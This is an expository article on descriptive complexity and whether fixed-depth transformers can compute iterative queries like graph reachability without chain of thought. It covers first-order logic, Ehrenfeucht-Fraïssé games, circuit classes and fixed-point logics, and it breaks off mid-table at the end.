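# Do logical limits on iteration bound what a fixed-depth transformer can compute without chain of thought?

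## What is being compared: logical formulas and a single forward pass

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all of today's large language models. It processes a text in a fixed number of stages, called layers, and outputs one more piece of text. Researchers who study its expressive power ask which problems such a network could solve with the best possible internal numbers, whether or not training would ever find them. Much of this research draws on descriptive complexity, a branch of logic that measures a problem's difficulty by how rich a language is needed to state it.

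McCulloch and Pitts related neural networks to propositional logic as early as 1943, but work relating transformers to formal logic is recent. When Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023) wrote *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, they knew of only one earlier attempt, by Merrill and Sabharwal. The connection is attractive because some problems seem to require repeating a step as many times as the input demands, and neither a formula of the simplest logic nor a transformer limited to a single forward pass has an obvious way to do that.

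### Structures, queries and formulas

Take six points with the numbers 0 to 5, and this list of one-way connections between them:

4→2, 0→3, 2→5, 3→4, 1→2

A path leads from point 0 to point 5 through points 3, 4 and 2. Finding it requires jumping around the list, because the connections are not listed in the order the path uses them. If the connection 3→4 were removed, there would be no path from 0 to 5.

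A logician treats the list as a finite structure, which is a finite set of elements with relations on them. The elements here are the six points. The only relation, E (for "edge"), holds for the pairs (4,2), (0,3), (2,5), (3,4) and (1,2). The starting point, 0, is also named s, and the target, 5, is named t. Strings can be treated as finite structures too. Immerman's textbook *Descriptive Complexity* (1999) represents the string 01101 as the positions 0 to 4 in their usual order, with a relation that holds for positions 1, 2 and 4, where the string has ones.

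A query is a question that one can ask, in the same form, of every finite structure of a given kind. "Can t be reached from s?" is a query on graphs with two marked points. The list above is one of infinitely many structures it applies to, and a method that works only for this list does not answer the query.

First-order logic is a language for stating queries. Its formulas start from basic statements such as E(x,y) and x = y, and combine them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and two quantifiers, ∃z ("there is an element z such that") and ∀z ("for all elements z"). That t is one step from s is simply

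E(s,t)

and that t is two steps from s is

∃z (E(s,z) ∧ E(z,t)).

Evaluating the second formula on the example means trying each of the six points as z. Only z = 3 satisfies the first half, since the only connection out of 0 goes to 3. The second half then requires a connection from 3 to 5, which is not in the list, so the formula is false.

One could go on adding a quantifier for every further step, but Immerman's textbook has a more economical scheme. Write D1(x,y) for "x = y ∨ E(x,y)", which is true when y is at most one step from x. Then define:

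- D2(x,y) as ∃z (D1(x,z) ∧ D1(z,y))
- D4(x,y) as ∃z (D2(x,z) ∧ D2(z,y))
- D8(x,y) as ∃z (D4(x,z) ∧ D4(z,y))

Each formula splits the path at a midpoint. In the example, D4(s,t) is true with 4 as the midpoint, because 0 reaches 4 in two steps through 3, and 4 reaches 5 in two steps through 2. The quantifier depth, which is the number of quantifiers nested inside one another, is one for D2, two for D4 and three for D8. Each extra level doubles the path length covered, so ten levels cover paths of 1,024 steps and twenty levels cover paths of more than a million.

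That is a long way, but it is still a fixed limit. In a graph of n points, the shortest path from s to t can take n − 1 steps, so covering it takes a depth of about log₂ n, which grows with the graph. Expressing "in any number of steps" this way would require D1 or D2 or D4 or D8 and so on without end, but a formula must be finite. Each of these formulas therefore gives the wrong answer on a long enough chain of points. This argument rules out only one family of formulas, but logicians have also proved that no other first-order formula defines reachability.

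A separate proof is necessary because fixed depth can handle some problems that seem to need more steps for longer inputs. People add two long numbers digit by digit from the right, carrying as they go, which takes as many steps as there are digits. But Immerman gives a first-order formula for the sum of two binary numbers that yields all the digits at once. A carry arrives at position x exactly when some position y to the right of x has a 1 in both numbers, and every position z between x and y has a 1 in at least one of them. This condition uses two nested quantifiers regardless of the numbers' length, and each quantifier can be checked in parallel. Immerman's lecture slides picture the quantifier ∀x as a machine with one processor for each element. A shared memory cell starts at 1, and any processor whose element fails the test writes a 0 into it, so the check takes one parallel step however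 many elements there are.

### Layers, the forward pass and chain of thought

A transformer receives the list of connections as a string of tokens (here the numbers, arrows and commas), with the question at the end. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the standard set-up described in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), this vector is the sum of two others, one that depends on the token and one that depends on its position.

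Each layer then changes all the vectors in two operations, and the first of these is attention. For every pair of positions i and j the layer computes a score, by multiplying the two vectors by learned matrices and taking the dot product of the results. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight(i,j) = exp(score(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i,k))

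Position i then receives a weighted sum of the linearly transformed vectors at all positions j, and the layer adds this sum to the vector already at i. A layer usually has several of these mechanisms, called attention heads, working in parallel. In models that generate text, the sum at position i includes only the vectors from i and earlier positions.

The second operation applies the same small network to each position separately. The network multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, replaces negative entries with zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. Because the network uses only that position's vector, information moves between positions only through attention.

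A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. The vector at the last position then determines a single output token. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barceló, 2025) therefore treats a transformer as a function from strings to tokens, which makes it comparable with a query. One can ask whether the transformer outputs "yes" on exactly the strings that encode graphs in which t is reachable from s.

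A forward pass might solve the example by following one step of the path per layer. Suppose the early layers have gathered each connection into a single vector. In the next layer, the last position could give nearly all its attention weight to the connection that starts at 0 and copy its endpoint, 3. The layer after that could look up the connection that starts at 3, and so on. Cleverer arrangements may cover more of the path per layer, as D4 and D8 do per quantifier. But the model has a fixed depth, which means that its number of layers is part of its design and doesn't grow with the input. A list of six thousand connections passes through exactly as many layers as a list of six. A longer input adds positions, and so more parallel work, but no more sequential steps.

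Chain of thought lets the model run more than one pass before it answers. After each pass, a program appends the token the model outputs to the input, and the model runs again on the longer string. If the original input is w and the first output is a₁, the second pass runs on wa₁, the third on wa₁a₂, and so on. In the example, the outputs might be 3, 4, 2, 5 and then "yes". Each pass has the same fixed depth, but the number of passes can grow with the length of the path, and the intermediate tokens carry the result of each step to the next. Without chain of thought, the first token the model outputs has to be the answer.

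A formula has a fixed number of nested quantifiers and a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and neither number grows with the input. A quantifier ranges over all elements at once, much as attention draws on many positions at once, and in both cases the next level works with the result. This analogy proves nothing by itself. A quantifier returns only true or false, while attention returns an average, and an average over n positions can encode a count. One layer might therefore compute something that no fixed number of nested first-order quantifiers can express. Researchers use circuits as a common measure to compare the two.

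### Circuits as the common measure

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. Since a circuit has a fixed number of input bits, solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. The family is uniform if some simple procedure generates each circuit from its input length alone.

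A circuit takes bits as input, so a graph has to be written as bits. Immerman's encoding uses one bit for every ordered pair of points to record whether a connection exists, then gives the numbers of s and t in binary. The six-point example takes 36 + 3 + 3 = 42 bits. Any such encoding also puts the points in an order, which a bare graph does not have, and that order affects what one can prove.

A first-order formula can be converted into a circuit almost mechanically. ∃z becomes an OR gate and ∀z becomes an AND gate, each with one input per element. With s and t fixed, the two-step formula for six points becomes six AND gates, one for each candidate midpoint, feeding one OR gate. For a thousand points, the circuit has a thousand AND gates and one OR gate, so it is larger but its depth is still two.

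A transformer can also be unrolled into a circuit. The basic argument, which Kolaitis and Sengupta take from work by Hao, Angluin and Frank, is to build a small circuit for each operation inside a layer and then connect the layers. The resulting circuit has constant depth because the number of layers is constant. The types of gates needed depend on the form of attention and on how many bits the model uses to store each number. For instance, averaging n numbers of about log n bits each requires gates that can count.

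Complexity theorists sort problems into classes according to such resources, and six of these classes matter here. In the definitions, n is the length of the input, and "polynomial" means at most some fixed power of n.

- AC0 is the class of yes/no problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates solve with constant depth and polynomial size, where a gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC0 is the same with majority gates added, which put out 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, so that the circuits can count.
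- NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits solve with depth proportional to log n, where a gate has at most two inputs.
- L is the class of problems that an ordinary step-by-step machine solves with about log n bits of working memory, enough to hold a few positions in the input but not to copy it.
- NL allows the same memory but lets the machine branch at every step, and the answer is yes if at least one branch ends in yes. (For reachability, each branch tries one path and stores only the current point and a step count.)
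- P is the class of problems that an ordinary machine solves in a polynomial number of steps.

Each class contains the one before it:

AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

Researchers have proved only the first of these inclusions to be strict, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a large batch of AI-generated proofs from October, lists no result showing that any of the others is strict.

First-order logic with order and arithmetic on positions defines exactly the problems in uniform AC0, and adding a majority quantifier gives exactly uniform TC0, as Kolaitis and Sengupta recount. A proof that some kind of transformer stays inside one of these uniform classes therefore also shows that the corresponding logic can define every problem those transformers can solve.

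Such a limit concerns whether one fixed transformer can answer a given query correctly at every input length, without any intermediate tokens. Real models have a context window with a fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens, but in this theory the input length is not a property of the transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta compare the transformer with a finite automaton, a simple machine that can process strings of any length. For any single maximum length, some transformer with enough layers and enough width will answer a reachability question correctly, just as some formula in the series D1, D2, D4 will. The number of bits per stored number and the size of the vectors may grow with the input length n, but Kolaitis and Sengupta always hold the number of layers constant. Theorists also study transformers whose number of layers grows with n, but those no longer have fixed depth.

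## Queries that first-order logic cannot express

Each of the formulas D1, D2, D4 and so on fails on a long enough chain, but this does not rule out another first-order formula that defines reachability on graphs of every size, as Immerman's carry formula does for addition at every length. Ruling that out requires an argument about all first-order formulas, which logicians usually organise by quantifier depth. For each depth q, they look for two graphs that have different answers to the query but on which every formula of depth q has the same truth value. If such a pair exists for every q, no first-order formula defines the query, because every formula has a finite depth.

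An older tool, the compactness theorem, shows that no first-order formula defines connectivity on all graphs, but it leaves open whether one does on finite graphs. Connectivity is the query whether a path leads from every point of a graph to every other. By the compactness theorem, if some structure satisfies each finite part of an infinite list of first-order conditions, then some structure satisfies the whole list. In the lecture slides *Finite Model Theory* (2018), Suciu supposes that a formula ψ defines connectivity and adds the conditions that no path of length 1 leads from c to d, that no path of length 2 does, and so on for every length. Any finite number of these conditions hold together in a connected graph where c and d are far enough apart, so by the theorem some graph satisfies them all. That graph is connected but has no path from c to d, a contradiction. However, the graph may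 be infinite, so ruling out a formula that is correct on all finite graphs takes a game.

### The Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé game

Roland Fraïssé developed the method in the early 1950s, and Ehrenfeucht (1961), in *An application of games to the completeness problem for formalized theories*, recast it as a game between two players. Most authors now call them Spoiler and Duplicator, though Immerman's chapter *Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé Games* has Samson and Delilah. The players have two structures, A and B, in full view, and they agree on a number of turns, q. Each turn has two steps:

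1. Spoiler picks an element of A or of B.
2. Duplicator answers with an element of the other structure.

Spoiler tries to expose a difference between A and B, and may pick from either structure at each turn. After q turns there are q pairs, (a₁,b₁) to (a_q,b_q). Duplicator wins if the picks in A relate to one another exactly as their partners in B do. On graphs, this means that aᵢ = aⱼ exactly when bᵢ = bⱼ, and that there is an edge from aᵢ to aⱼ exactly when there is one from bᵢ to bⱼ.

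The game matters because of a theorem: Duplicator can force a win in q turns exactly when A and B satisfy the same sentences of quantifier depth up to q. (A sentence is a formula in which a quantifier governs every variable, so that it is simply true or false of a structure.)

If Duplicator can always avoid losing in q turns, no sentence of depth q separates A from B, because Spoiler could use such a sentence to win. Suppose the sentence ∃x ψ(x) is true in A and false in B. Spoiler picks an element of A that makes ψ true, and whatever Duplicator picks in B makes ψ false. The picked elements now differ on ψ, whose depth is one less. If the next quantifier is ∀, Spoiler picks a counterexample from the structure where the formula is false. After at most q turns, the picked elements differ on a formula without quantifiers, such as E(x,y), and Duplicator has lost.

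### One long cycle against two short ones

Let A be a cycle of 16 points, numbered 0 to 15, and let B be two separate cycles of 8 points each. All connections run both ways. Only A is connected. The players agree to play three turns.

Spoiler starts with a point in the first short cycle. All points look the same so far, so Duplicator may answer with any point of A, say 0. Spoiler then picks a point in the second short cycle. No path joins Spoiler's two points, but paths join all points of A, so Duplicator cannot match this. Duplicator's best answer is 8, opposite 0 on the long cycle. Spoiler has one pick left. If Spoiler picks 4, halfway between 0 and 8, Duplicator answers with any other point of B that is not next to either earlier pick. If Spoiler picks 1, which is next to 0, Duplicator picks a neighbour of Spoiler's first point. Duplicator wins, even though A is connected and B is not.

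Spoiler's other openings fail too. If Spoiler's second pick is at most two steps from the first, Duplicator copies the distance. If it is three or more steps away, or in another cycle, Duplicator can answer with any point at least three steps away, because one further pick can't be adjacent to both points.

Spoiler would win with five turns. After the second turn, Duplicator's points in A are at most eight steps apart, while their partners lie in different cycles. Spoiler picks the midpoint in A. Duplicator must answer in one of the two short cycles, so the midpoint and one of the two earlier points now have partners in different cycles and are at most four steps apart. Repeating this move reduces the distance to at most two on the fourth turn and one on the fifth, when two adjacent points of A have partners that are not adjacent. This strategy corresponds to the sentence ∀x ∀y D8(x,y), which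 has depth five (two for the universal quantifiers and three for D8). The sentence is true of the 16-point cycle, where no two points are more than eight steps apart, and false of the pair of short cycles.

Longer cycles let Duplicator win games with more turns. *Counting and Locality over Finite Structures*, a survey by Libkin and Nurmonen, gives Duplicator a rule for a game of any length. After turn j of a q-turn game, distances between chosen points must be the same in both graphs up to 2^(q−j), and larger distances may differ. This limit halves with every turn and reaches 1 at the end, when only direct connections matter. Duplicator can follow the rule when one graph is a cycle of 2^(q+1) points and the other is two cycles of 2^q points each. So for every q, some connected graph and some disconnected graph agree on all sentences of depth q, which means that no first-order sentence defines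 connectivity.

First-order logic cannot express reachability either. If some formula ρ(x,y) were true exactly when a path leads from x to y, the sentence ∀x ∀y ρ(x,y) would define connectivity. The same limit applies to directed graphs, since a formula that worked on all of them would also have to work on these cycles. Mahmoud (2014), in *The Power of the Depth of Iteration in Defining Relations by Induction*, traces the observation to Aho and Ullman, who showed it in 1979 for relational calculus, a database query language with exactly the power of first-order logic.

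### Locality

Writing out winning strategies is tedious, and a theorem of Hanf's often makes it unnecessary. The distance between two points is the number of steps on the shortest path between them, ignoring the direction of the connections. The neighbourhood of radius r around a point consists of all points within distance r and the connections among them. If two graphs have equally many points with each shape of neighbourhood, and r is large enough for q, then the graphs satisfy the same sentences of depth q. Hanf proved a version for infinite structures, and Fagin, Stockmeyer and Vardi adapted it to finite ones.

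The required radius r varies between proofs. Immerman uses 2^q, *Non-characterizability of belief revision* (2014) uses (3^q − 1)/2, and the lecture notes *Topics in Logic and Complexity* (Dawar, 2010) use 3^q. For q = 3, these give 8, 13 and 27. An impossibility proof only requires that the radius not grow with the size of the graph.

For radius 8, we can compare one cycle of 36 points with two cycles of 18. In either graph, the neighbourhood of every point is a path of 17 points, with the point itself in the middle and eight on each side. Both graphs have 36 such points, so they agree on all sentences of depth three. These cycles are more than twice as long as the ones in the game above, but the proof only requires counting the points in each graph.

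The proof of the theorem again gives Duplicator a strategy. In Dawar's version, Duplicator ensures that after k turns the neighbourhoods of radius 3^(q−k) around the picked points look the same in both graphs. When Spoiler picks a point close to an earlier one, Duplicator copies the pick inside the matching neighbourhood. When Spoiler picks a point far from all earlier ones, Duplicator needs a point that is also far from them and has the same surroundings, and the equal counts ensure that one exists. The radius shrinks with each turn, so deeper formulas need larger neighbourhoods.

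Gaifman's theorem concerns a single formula instead of a pair of graphs. Any first-order formula φ(x,y) is equivalent to a combination, using "and", "or" and "not", of two kinds of statement. Some describe the neighbourhoods of x and y up to a fixed radius. The others don't involve x or y, and are true when the graph contains a given number of points, far apart from one another, whose neighbourhoods all have a certain property. Libkin and Nurmonen give (7^q − 1)/2 as a bound on the radius around x and y, which is 24 for q = 2 and 171 for q = 3.

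This gives a proof that first-order logic cannot define directed reachability, and the proof needs only one graph for each formula depth. Suppose φ(x,y) is a formula of depth two, evaluated on the chain 0→1→2→…→100. The neighbourhoods of radius 24 around the points 25 and 75 are two separate stretches of chain, 1 to 49 and 51 to 99, with identical structure. Swapping the two points therefore doesn't change the truth of the statements about x and y, and the other statements don't depend on x and y. So φ(25,75) and φ(75,25) are both true or both false. But a path leads from 25 to 75 and none leads back, so φ does not define reachability. The same argument works for greater depths on a longer chain.

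However, rewriting a formula in Gaifman's local form can require greater quantifier depth. Grohe and Schweikardt (2026), in *A Rank-Preserving Gaifman Normal Form*, give what they believe is the first example. Their formula has depth two and is true when some red point has no blue neighbour and cannot be reached from x by a two-step walk.

These locality arguments only work for structures without a built-in order. An order relates every element to every other, so any two elements are at distance one and a neighbourhood of radius one is the whole structure. Libkin and Nurmonen point out that the locality theorems then prove nothing. Strings always have an order, so these proofs don't carry over directly to a transformer's inputs.

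### How far a given depth reaches

The halving in the game is the midpoint formula in reverse. In general form the formula is

D_{2^(k+1)}(x,y) = ∃z (D_{2^k}(x,z) ∧ D_{2^k}(z,y)),

starting from D1(x,y), which has no quantifiers. Each new quantifier encloses two copies of the shorter formula, but the copies stand side by side, so the depth goes up by only one while the distance doubles. Depth q is therefore enough for distances up to 2^q.

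For q = 3, take a chain of nine points, 0 to 8, and ask whether D8(0,8) holds. The outermost quantified variable takes the value 4. At the second level, the variable takes the value 2 in one copy of the formula and 6 in the other. At the third level, the values in the four copies are 1, 3, 5 and 7, leaving eight single steps to check. The written-out formula has seven quantifiers, nested at most three deep. For q = 10, it has 1,023 quantifiers, nested at most ten deep, and 1,024 single-step checks. Immerman notes that three variable names are enough at any depth, because each level can reuse a name no longer used by the level above.

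A first-order formula of quantifier depth two cannot express that two points are at most eight steps apart. Such a formula would have to be true of the ends of a nine-point chain, which are eight steps apart, and false of the ends of a ten-point chain, which are nine steps apart. But Duplicator wins the two-turn game on these chains, with the ends counting as already picked, so no formula of depth two can distinguish them. Every point lies within four steps of one end, so Duplicator can answer Spoiler's first pick with a point at the same distance from the same end. The gap to the other end is then at least four steps in both chains, and Spoiler's one remaining pick can distinguish two gaps only if one of them is two steps or less. Immerman proves that, in general, expressing distance 2^q requires depth q, so a formula for a path of 1,024 steps needs a depth of at least ten.

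Together these results narrowly bound the quantifier depth needed to express connectivity. For graphs of up to a million points, a depth of 22 suffices, with two universal quantifiers and twenty levels of midpoints to cover 999,999 steps. A depth of 18 is not enough, because a graph of one cycle with 524,288 points and a graph of two cycles half that size satisfy the same sentences of that depth. The required depth grows slowly but without limit, so connectivity is inexpressible only when one sentence must work for graphs of all sizes.

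### Other queries out of reach

The same few constructions prove that first-order logic cannot express the standard examples. In each case, q is the quantifier depth of the formulas being ruled out, and r is the radius that Hanf's theorem requires for that depth.

- **Connectivity:** one cycle of 4r + 4 points and two cycles of 2r + 2 have the same neighbourhoods in the same numbers.
- **Reachability:** s and t can lie on opposite sides of one long cycle or in two separate cycles, and their surroundings look the same.
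- **Acyclicity** (whether a graph is free of cycles): Immerman compares a chain of 2^(q+3) points with a chain of half that length plus a cycle of the other half.
- **Two-colourability** (whether two colours are enough to give connected points different colours): a cycle of even length passes and one of odd length fails, so Dawar sets one cycle of 4r + 6 points against two of 2r + 3.
- **Even size** (whether the number of elements is even): on bare sets of q and q + 1 points, Duplicator answers each new point with a new point and never runs out.

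Connectivity, reachability, acyclicity and two-colourability all involve following connections over any distance, which first-order logic cannot do. Adding an operator that repeats a step makes these queries definable. One such extension is least fixed-point logic, FO(LFP), which applies a definable rule until nothing new appears. However, FO(LFP) still cannot define even size without an order.

The reason is symmetry. All points in a bare set are alike, so a rule that collects points must add all of them at once or none. Pairs come in only two kinds, those that repeat a point and those with two different points, so a rule that collects pairs stops after at most two rounds that add anything. Triples come in five kinds, depending on which entries are equal, so a rule that collects triples stops after at most five. In general, the limit on useful rounds depends on how many entries the rule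 handles, not on the size of the set. One can therefore write out those rounds as an ordinary first-order formula, which Duplicator's strategy on bare sets defeats like any other.

Immerman measures the same obstacle by counting variables. Without an order on the points, telling whether their number is odd or even on graphs with n or more points takes n + 1 variables. An FO(LFP) formula has a fixed number of variables, so no single formula works for graphs of every size. An order removes the difficulty, because a recursive rule can then mark the first point and every second point after it. The last point is left unmarked exactly when the number of points is even.

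## Logics with iteration and how many rounds each query needs

Operators that repeat a step let a logic define reachability and similar queries, but some queries need far more repetitions than others. A good rule decides reachability among a million points in 21 rounds, while the best known rules for some other queries can take about as many rounds as there are points.

### Three operators

Deterministic transitive closure, or DTC, follows a chain for as long as there is only one way to go. Given a relation E, it ignores every connection that leaves a point with several exits:

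E_d(x,y) = E(x,y) ∧ ∀z (E(x,z) → z = y)

DTC(E)(x,y) is true when y is x or can be reached from x by steps of E_d. In the six-point example (4→2, 0→3, 2→5, 3→4, 1→2), no point has more than one exit, so E_d is the same as E. Starting from 0, the first round reaches 3, the second 4, the third 2 and the fourth 5, where the chain ends.

Adding the connection 0→1 gives point 0 two exits, so E_d contains neither of them and DTC(E)(0,5) becomes false, although two paths now lead from 0 to 5. The transitive-closure operator, TC, uses all connections. From 0, it reaches 1 and 3 in the first round, 2 and 4 in the second, and 5 in the third.

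Both operators also work on pairs or longer tuples of elements, which makes them more powerful. In *Languages That Capture Complexity Classes*, Immerman uses pairs to define addition on ordered structures. One step leads from (x,y) to (x−1,y+1), and x + y = z holds exactly when repeated steps lead from (x,y) to (0,z). For 3 + 2, the steps are (3,2), (2,3), (1,4), (0,5). Pairs also define the "same generation" query from database theory, which asks whether two people descend from a common ancestor through equally many generations. Each step replaces each person with one of their parents, and the answer is yes if repeated steps can lead both to the same person.

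The least fixed-point operator, LFP, repeatedly applies a first-order rule to build up a relation R. R starts empty. In each round, R becomes the set of all tuples that satisfy the rule given the current R, and the process stops when a round changes nothing. R may occur in the rule only under an even number of negations, so a tuple that has entered R never leaves it. Without this restriction, the rule "x is in R if x is not in R" would make R alternate forever between the empty set and the full set. If R holds k-tuples over n elements, there are only n^k tuples to add, so R stops growing after at most n^k rounds.

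TC is a special case of LFP, but LFP can also handle a rule that contains "for all". Alternating reachability is the standard example. Two players, here Reacher and Blocker, move a token along the connections of a graph. Each point belongs to one of them, who chooses the next move there. Reacher wants the token to arrive at t. Let W be the set of points from which Reacher can force this, and let A(x) mean that x belongs to Blocker. The rule is

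W(x) := x = t ∨ (¬A(x) ∧ ∃z (E(x,z) ∧ W(z))) ∨ (A(x) ∧ ∃z E(x,z) ∧ ∀z (E(x,z) → W(z))).

Reacher needs only one good exit at Reacher's own points, but at Blocker's points there must be at least one exit and every exit must be good for Reacher.

Suppose the connections are s→a, s→b, a→c, a→d, b→c, b→e, c→t and d→c, with a and b belonging to Blocker and the other points to Reacher. The first round puts t into W. The second adds c, which leads directly to t, and the third adds d, which leads to c. Point a can enter only after both of its exits, c and d, are in W, so it is added in the fourth round. The fifth adds s, and the sixth adds nothing. Point b never enters W, although it has a path to t through c, because Blocker can move to the dead end e instead.

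### The classes these logics capture

On ordered structures, FO(DTC) defines exactly the queries in L, FO(TC) exactly those in NL, and FO(LFP) exactly those in P. Logicians say that each logic "captures" its class. *Fixed-Point Definability and Polynomial Time on Chordal Graphs and Line Graphs* (2010) recounts that Immerman and Vardi independently proved the result for P in 1982 and that Immerman proved the other two in 1983.

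The proof for NL turns a computation into a reachability question. A snapshot of a machine with about log n bits of memory consists of its internal state, its position in the input, and its memory contents. Since log n bits can name one of n elements, a fixed number of variables can encode a snapshot. A formula can then express that the machine goes from one snapshot to another in a single step, and TC expresses that some series of steps leads from the starting snapshot to an accepting one. A deterministic machine has only one possible next snapshot, so DTC is enough for L. In the other direction, an NL machine can evaluate TC by guessing a path one point at a time.

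Every query that fixed-point logic defines is in P, because the fixed point takes at most n^k rounds, each round tests n^k tuples, and testing one tuple against a first-order rule takes polynomial time. The proof that the logic also defines every problem in P uses complete problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and first-order formulas can translate every other problem in the class into it. *First-Order Reductions*, a chapter of Immerman's textbook, explains that a logic closed under such translations contains a whole class if it defines one problem complete for that class. Alternating reachability is complete for P, and the rule for W defines it.

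The order matters because a machine reads its input in sequence, and the formula for "next step" has to refer to the next position. Without an order, the theorem for P fails because FO(LFP) cannot express whether a structure has an even number of elements, which a polynomial-time machine can easily check.

Immerman's original proof for NL allowed TC only outside negations. Lifting this restriction adds no power, though Immerman suspected it would, because NL is closed under complement. This means that NL machines can confirm that no path exists as well as that one does. Senellart and Gnatenko (2026), in *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*, used the proof checker Lean to verify this closure and the equivalence of FO(LFP) and P.

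The capture theorems turn open problems about machines into open problems about logic. For instance, NL differs from P if and only if LFP can define some query that TC cannot. But the theorems don't specify how many rounds each query needs, which matters for a model with a limited number of layers.

### Rounds as parallel time

One can define reachability by extending paths a single step at a time,

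R(x,y) := x = y ∨ E(x,y) ∨ ∃z (E(x,z) ∧ R(z,y)),

or by joining two paths that the rule has already found,

R(x,y) := x = y ∨ E(x,y) ∨ ∃z (R(x,z) ∧ R(z,y)).

The second rule is known as squaring, and it does for all pairs of points what pointer doubling does along a single chain. Both rules give the same relation in the end. On the original six-point list they add these pairs, apart from the pairs (x,x), which both add in round 1:

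| Round | One step at a time | Squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,3), (1,2), (2,5), (3,4), (4,2) | (0,3), (1,2), (2,5), (3,4), (4,2) |
| 2 | (0,4), (1,5), (3,2), (4,5) | (0,4), (1,5), (3,2), (4,5) |
| 3 | (0,2), (3,5) | (0,2), (3,5), (0,5) |
| 4 | (0,5) | none |
| 5 | none | |

Squaring saves only one round here, but it saves many more on longer chains. After r rounds, the single-step rule covers distances up to r, while squaring covers distances up to 2^(r−1). On a chain of a million points, the single-step rule needs 999,999 rounds and squaring needs 21.

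Immerman, in *Parallel Computation and Inductive Definitions*, shows how to write such a rule as a block of quantifiers that one can simply repeat. For squaring, the block is

(∀z.M₁)(∃z)(∀u,v.M₂)(∃x,y.M₃)

where ∀z.M₁ means "for all z such that M₁", and similarly for the others. The conditions are:

- M₁: x and y are different points and no connection leads from x to y.
- M₂: (u,v) is either (x,z) or (z,y).
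- M₃: (x,y) is (u,v).

If x and y are equal or joined by an edge, no z satisfies M₁, so the whole formula is true. Otherwise ∃z selects a midpoint, and the quantifiers over u and v apply the rest of the formula to both halves of the path. The last part of the block renames the ends of each half x and y, so that another copy of the block can follow. Writing the block r times, followed by "false", gives exactly the relation after r rounds.

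A path of 1,024 steps needs 11 copies, which gives a formula much shorter than D1024 written out in full, but with quantifiers nested 66 deep instead of ten.

FO[t(n)] is the class of queries definable by repeating some fixed block about t(n) times for structures with n elements. Immerman proved that these are exactly the queries that a parallel machine can answer in time proportional to t(n), provided t(n) is at most polynomial and simple enough to compute. The machine has polynomially many processors, which work in lockstep and share one memory. If several processors write to the same place at once, the lowest-numbered one succeeds.

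*Parallelism*, another chapter of Immerman's textbook, proves both directions. To evaluate a repeated block, the machine works from right to left and uses one processor for each assignment of values to the variables. Each quantifier takes three machine steps, in which the processors write to shared memory cells as in Immerman's picture of ∀x. Conversely, a first-order rule can define every bit in the machine after step t from the bits at earlier steps, so each machine step takes one round.

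The same classes arise from uniform circuits with the gates of AC0 and depth proportional to t(n). A constant t(n) gives AC0 itself, and allowing any polynomial gives P. NC lies between them and is the class of queries for which a polylogarithmic number of rounds is enough, meaning at most some fixed power of log n. *Parallelism* similarly shows that repeated blocks containing the majority quantifier correspond to circuits of the same depth that can count.

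A query that needs few rounds can still need a lot of work in each round. The number of processors depends on the number of variables in the rule. Squaring uses three variables because it tries every midpoint for every pair of points, so a million points give about 10^18 combinations per round.

### Growing slowly and growing fast

A query "needs iteration" can mean that no fixed number of rounds is enough for inputs of every size. Reachability and parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) both need iteration in this sense. The chapter *Lower Bounds* in Immerman's textbook proves that parity takes at least some constant times log n / log log n rounds, whatever arithmetic on positions the formulas may use. The same bound holds for reachability, because first-order formulas can translate parity into reachability. The best known method for reachability, squaring, takes about log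 n rounds, which is more than the lower bound by a factor of only about log log n.

"Needs iteration" can also mean that a query is inherently sequential, so that no polylogarithmic number of rounds is enough. Alternating reachability may be such a query. The natural rule for it takes up to n rounds on a graph of n points, as Mahmoud notes, and squaring doesn't help in any obvious way. Squaring works for ordinary reachability because a long path always has a midpoint, and the two halves can be checked independently. A winning strategy for Reacher has to cover every choice Blocker might make, and different choices can send the token along routes that don't meet again before t. The strategy may then have a large set of halfway points instead of a single midpoint, and there are far too many possible sets to try them all.

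Since alternating reachability is complete for P, a polylogarithmic method for it would yield one for every query in P, and NC would equal P. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. For structures without an order, *Lower Bounds* proves that a quantifier depth of 2^(√(log n) − 1), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of log n, is too small to express alternating reachability. Proving the same bound for ordered structures would separate NC from P.

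Horn satisfiability, which Immerman also lists as complete for P, is much the same problem. It asks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of facts ("p"), rules ("if p and q, then r") and prohibitions ("not both p and q"). The usual method starts from the facts and applies all the rules in rounds until nothing new follows, then looks for a violated prohibition. The game above becomes the fact t and the rules "if t, then c", "if c, then d", "if c and d, then a", "if c and e, then b", "if a, then s" and "if b, then s". Adding the prohibition "not s" makes the list unsatisfiable, and the contradiction appears after five rounds, as many as it took for s to enter W. The difficulty comes from the rules with several premises. If every rule had only one premise, deriving s from t would be ordinary reachability, and squaring would work.

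The word problem of S5 can be solved in parallel. S5 is the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the problem is to find the combined effect of n rearrangements performed one after another. Carrying them out in order takes n steps, but the grouping doesn't affect the result, so one can combine neighbours in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight rearrangements become four, then two, then one. *Parallelism* uses this tree of pairings to prove that NC1 contains every regular language, that is, every set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. Each leaf holds a table of how one symbol changes the automaton's state, and each node above combines two tables into one.

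Immerman and Landau show in *The Complexity of Iterated Multiplication* that products of this kind are complete for most of the natural low-level complexity classes, with the class depending on the group or other algebraic system the elements come from. For S5 the class is NC1, by Barrington's theorem.

The table compares these queries on ordered structures. In the S5 row, n is the number of rearrangements, and in the Horn row, it is the number of true-or-false variables.

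| Query | Logic | Class | Rounds, one step at a time | Fewest rounds known, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of pointers | FO(DTC) | complete for L | up to n − 1 | log n |
| Undirected reachability | FO(DTC) | complete for L | up to n − 1 | log n |
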